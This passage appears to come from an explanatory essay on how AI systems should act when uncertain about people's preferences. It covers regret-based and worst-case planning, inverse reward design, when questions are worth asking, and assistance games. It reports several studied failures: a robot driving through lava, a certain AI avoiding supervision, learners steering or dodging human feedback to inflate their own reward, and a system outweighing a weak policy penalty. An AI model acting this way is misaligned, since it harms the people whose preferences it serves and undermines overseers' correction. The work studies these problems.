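|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brings sun | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Brings rain | 6 | 11 | 8.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Leaves the weather alone | 8 | 10.5 | 9.25 | 8 | 2 |
| Asks, then acts on the answer | 10 − c | 11 − c | 10.5 − c | 10 − c | c |

If the AI doesn't ask, sun is its best choice by all three measures. But if it were 90 per cent sure that the person was the gardener, rain would be worth 10.5 on average, more than sun. The other two measures ignore probabilities and would still favour sun. If $k$ could be 20 instead of 5, rain might be worth 26. Sun could then fall short of the best option by 16 and leaving the weather alone by 8, but rain by only 4. Of these three options, an AI that minimised its largest regret would choose rain, while one that prepared for the worst would still choose sun.

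Savage suggested the regret rule without endorsing it, and Regan and Boutilier (2012) apply it to unknown reward functions in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*. They prefer it to worst-case planning, which they find too conservative, and to averaging, which doesn't limit how large the loss can be. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, also limit the largest loss, because they assume the machine has no probabilities to average with. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) shows that the regret rule doesn't always give one answer, since many different ways of deciding who gets a treatment can tie for the smallest worst-case regret.

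An AI that averages over the two tables can't learn their probabilities from behaviour. Both tables predict the same behaviour each morning, so an AI that starts by giving them equal chances will still do so after a thousand mornings. If its designers had started it at 90 per cent for the gardener, it would stay at 90 per cent and make it rain.

### How bad could it be?

Limiting $k$ to 0 or 5 assumed more than the person's mornings show, since they are compatible with any value of $k$. If $k$ can be any number, rain has no worst case to compare with sun's, because $k$ could always be lower. The largest regret is also infinite for both rain and sun, because the person might hate or love rain without limit.

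Both rules therefore need bounds on $k(w)$. Lazzati and Metelli assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1, and Regan and Boutilier assume that a user or an expert has supplied limits. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that an AI can't usefully limit its worst regret if the set of possible reward functions is large enough and it can't learn more. A person's other choices sometimes provide a bound. A woman who stays in a wet city when she could afford to leave can't mind the rain more than she would mind moving. But an AI using the regret rule to choose between sun and rain would pick rain whenever the midpoint of its bounds was above 4, so a guess about the bounds can determine its choice, just as a guess about the probabilities can.

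### Inverse reward design

Programmers also leave things out when they write reward functions by hand. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function with maps of dirt and grass in mind, and doesn't think to penalise lava. When the robot encounters lava, it drives through it.

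Their method treats what Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, and only for the kind of place she had in mind. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights she wrote and $w$ the weights she really holds. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average features of the robot's routes, such as grass crossed, when it follows $\tilde w$ on her maps. The method assumes that

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto \exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)$$

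where $\beta$ measures how good she is at writing reward functions. Her maps have no lava, so the weight on lava doesn't affect this probability, and every possible weight stays as likely as it was before. The robot draws a sample of weights from its remaining beliefs and plans for the worst of them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps where 5 per cent of the squares were lava. Their robot entered the lava on fewer runs than one that took the written reward function literally. Their robot still avoided lava when it had only 50 raw measurements of each square and no lava sensor. Both robots did worse when software first sorted each square into a familiar type of terrain, because the software could mistake lava for the target.

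Such a robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected asking the designer further questions to help, and later work has tried this. The robot in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for environments where the reward function might fail and shows them to the designer before deployment. In a simplified driving task, this method found harder test cases and sped up the design. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines cautious planning with questions about unfamiliar features.

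*Pessimism about unknown unknowns inspires conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies worst-case planning to a machine's uncertainty about how the world works. It proves, under an assumption about the machine's models, that a sufficiently pessimistic machine is unlikely to cause an unprecedented event. This result could apply to lava, which Alice's robot has never encountered, but not to rain, which has happened before.

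### Is leaving things alone neutral?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that worst-case planning depends on the zero point of the utility scale, which is arbitrary. Subtracting 5 from all of the gardener's utilities doesn't change her preferences. But rain is then worth 6 under either table, while sun is worth 10 or 5, so an AI that prepares for the worst chooses rain. If the AI instead measures each option against doing nothing, sun is either 2 better or 0.5 worse, and rain is either 2 worse or 0.5 better, so the same rule leaves the weather alone. Neither regret nor the difference between two options' average utilities depends on the zero point.

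One option was to set the zero point at the robot's starting position, so that a very uncertain robot would stay where it was. Using typical routes from the training maps as the zero point gave better results in a preliminary test, though the best choice was expected to depend on the situation.

Leaving the weather alone still gives the first person 2 less than sun would, and the gardener 0.5 less than rain would. The best arguments for leaving it alone apply even if people don't like the present weather. People have planted crops and built houses to suit it, and many would want a say before an AI changed it. An AI that waits can usually act later, but it can't easily undo flooding a valley. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* shows that an irreversible early decision can make a large worst-case regret unavoidable, even if the person can tell the AI the true reward function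 afterwards.

With the lorries, it isn't clear what doing nothing would mean. The city's system could repeat last night's routes, restore the routes from before it existed, or let the drivers choose. Each option would expose different residents to the noise.

An AI could instead do only what the person could have done, such as carrying the umbrella, so $k$ would never matter. Developers of language models use a looser version of this rule by penalising a model for straying from a trusted policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that this penalty is unreliable when the trusted policy is a prediction of what someone would do. For a single action, the penalty is the logarithm of one over its predicted probability. If the woman could never reroute lorries, the true probability is zero and the penalty infinite. But a predictor rarely gives anything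 a probability of zero. If it gives rerouting a one in a million chance, the penalty is only about 14, and a system that expects to gain more than that will reroute the lorries anyway. Cohen and colleagues propose a stricter rule, "Don't do anything I mightn't do", but an AI that followed it would also have to refuse many useful things that nobody had ever been able to do.

### When is a question worth asking?

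A truthful answer lets the AI bring sun to the first person and rain to the gardener, which is worth 10.5 on average. Without it, the best the AI can do is 10. In general, if $y$ is the answer and $a$ the AI's action, the value of asking is

$$\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a) \mid y]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)] - c$$

which here is $0.5 - c$. *Value of Information* (2026) has AI assistants ask the question with the highest net value, and stop asking when no question has a positive one. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar rule in which long messages cost more than short ones.

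The 0.5 is for a single day. If the AI will set the weather every day and the person has a discount factor of 0.9, one answer is worth 5. The value also depends on how reliable the answer is. Suppose each person has a probability $r$ of giving the right answer. If the answer is "wet", rain is worth $6+5r$ on average, which beats sun only if $r$ is above 0.8. A 90 per cent reliable answer is therefore worth 0.25 for one day, and a 75 per cent reliable one is worth nothing because the AI would bring sun whatever the answer. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives a more general condition, that an answer has no value as information if it does not change the machine's beliefs, what it has permission to do, or the value of its later actions. Including permission is useful because a woman's "yes" can authorise a new lorry route even if it adds nothing to the system's information about whether she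 would like it.

The rules differ on when to ask, depending on $c$, the utility lost by asking. An AI that maximises average utility will ask if $c$ is less than 0.5. One that minimises its largest regret will ask for $c$ up to 0.8, because its best alternative is to bring rain with probability one in five, which loses 0.8 on average whichever table is right. With the utilities in the table, an AI that maximises its worst-case utility won't ask if $c$ is above zero, because sun guarantees 10 and asking guarantees only $10-c$.

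A few well-chosen questions can be enough for an AI to find a good policy. Regan and Boutilier simulated users with 50 unknown rewards and asked yes-or-no questions about the rewards that mattered most to the current plan. On average, it took fewer than 100 questions to find the best policy and prove that it was the best. By then, the ranges in which the rewards could lie still had 68 per cent of their original total width. But *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that low regret for one set of options doesn't generally carry over to another. A system that has asked enough questions to route lorries may therefore need to ask more if the city lets it close roads.

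According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), the usual way of training assistants on human ratings discourages them from asking what the user meant, because it rewards single responses that people rate highly. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains assistants on tasks that leave out some of the user's information, so that they can learn when a question is worth the user's effort.

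### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) builds uncertainty about preferences into a robot's task. In what researchers now call an assistance game, a person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences. The person knows these preferences, while the robot can only assign probabilities to what they might be. The robot should satisfy the preferences without adopting them, so if the person wants coffee, it should bring her some rather than want coffee itself.

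In one example, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot initially treats every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Suppose she makes two staples exactly when $\theta$ is below 1/3. A robot that sees her make two staples should act as if $\theta$ were 1/6, the average of the values still possible, and make 90 staples.

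She may do better by teaching the robot. If $\theta$ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples, and making one of each is worth 0.02 less to her than making two staples. But that choice can lead the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50 to her, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9.

Teaching could even reveal $k$. Suppose the AI brings sun every day, and both sides understand that carrying an umbrella in the sun is a request for permanent rain. Making the request lowers the value of a sunny day by 3, from 10 to 7. The gardener would gain 1 on every later day, which is worth 9 to her now with a discount factor of 0.9, so she makes the request. The first person would lose 4 on every later day, so he or she leaves the umbrella at home. Their behaviour now differs because the AI has given them influence over the weather.

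This depends on a shared understanding that may not exist. Like other work on assistance games, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) assumes that the person knows the robot's initial beliefs. The woman on the lorry route doesn't know what the city's system believes about noise, or which of her actions it would treat as a message.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot should maximise the average reward under its beliefs if nothing the person does or says can tell it more. In the weather example, the robot should choose sun, because of the equal chances its designers gave it. Uncertainty alone doesn't make a machine hold back, but it gives the machine a reason to ask when it can, which a wrongly certain machine lacks. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proves that a robot with no uncertainty about someone's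 utilities never does best by deferring to them, and that it avoids supervision if communication has a downside. A traffic system that had set the harm from lorries to zero would count time spent asking about them as wasted.

### Is it enough to be certain about the policy?

Michael Cohen and Rohin Shah discussed this kind of uncertainty online after Cohen published his proposal for IRL in general environments. Shah distinguished a machine that acts while uncertain about a utility function from one that acts on a single known function. Cohen didn't see the contrast, since being uncertain about a utility function means believing that one of the candidate functions is correct. He added that when behaviour doesn't identify the function, a Bayesian learner never becomes certain of it, even in the limit. Shah agreed, but asked why anyone would need to be certain of the utility function if they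 were certain of the policy. Cohen replied that perhaps they didn't disagree and that his point had been a tangent.

Shah's question is a good one when the AI has the same options as the person. A robot that carries the umbrella can determine exactly when to carry it without learning $k$.

But "the policy" could mean the person's policy or the AI's. In the weather example, the AI can be certain what the person does with an umbrella, but the person's policy includes no action for bringing rain. The AI needs its own policy, and which one is best depends on which of the compatible reward functions is correct.

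A missing action isn't always a problem, however. The person in the paperclip example can't make 90 staples, so the robot has no such action to copy. But once it knows that $\theta$ is below a third, it knows that 90 staples are worth at least 60 to her, more than anything else it can make. It is then certain what to do, even though it still doesn't know $\theta$. If its machines also made a noise that none of her choices affected, it would no longer be certain unless it knew how much the noise bothered her. So Shah's reply works when all the compatible reward functions agree on which of the AI's options is best, which is often true of household tasks but not of the weather or the lorries.

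### Influencing the answers

An AI that asks people about their preferences may also be able to influence the answers it gets. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies machines that learn a reward function while acting on it. It compares such a machine to a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and takes the first answer as final. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that their mother will say "banker" and their father "doctor", they can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask.

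A weather-controlling AI could have a similar incentive. Suppose it scores each day by the preferences it has learned by the end. It scores 11 if the person turns out to want rain and gets it, and 10 if they turn out to want sun and get it, so it would do better by persuading the person to like rain. Subtracting 5 from all the gardener's utilities would reduce the 11 to 6 and reverse the incentive, without changing what she wants.

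The machine may also avoid learning. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' simulations, both parents would have said "doctor". The learner didn't ask them, because until it did, it could count the banker's reward at half its value. It went straight for the money and scored 4.9 by its own calculation, but −0.1 by the reward function its parents would have given it.

Armstrong and colleagues propose making the correct reward function a fact that the machine can't affect. They compare telling a machine to follow the instructions that someone will put in an envelope in an hour with telling it to follow the instructions that person would have put there if nobody had switched the machine on. The machine could write its own instructions in either case, but in the second they would be no evidence of what the person would have written. Similarly, the city could define the woman's preferences as what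 she would have told an ordinary interviewer if the traffic system had never contacted her.

Somebody would have to define that interview precisely in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify the learning process while it runs, the machine will almost certainly be able to steer the process. But people would want to be able to modify it to correct mistakes. A fixed definition would also prevent the machine from learning from some honest changes of mind. If it gave the woman a month of quiet nights and she found that she missed the sound of the lorries, it would have to keep using the answer she would have given before that month.
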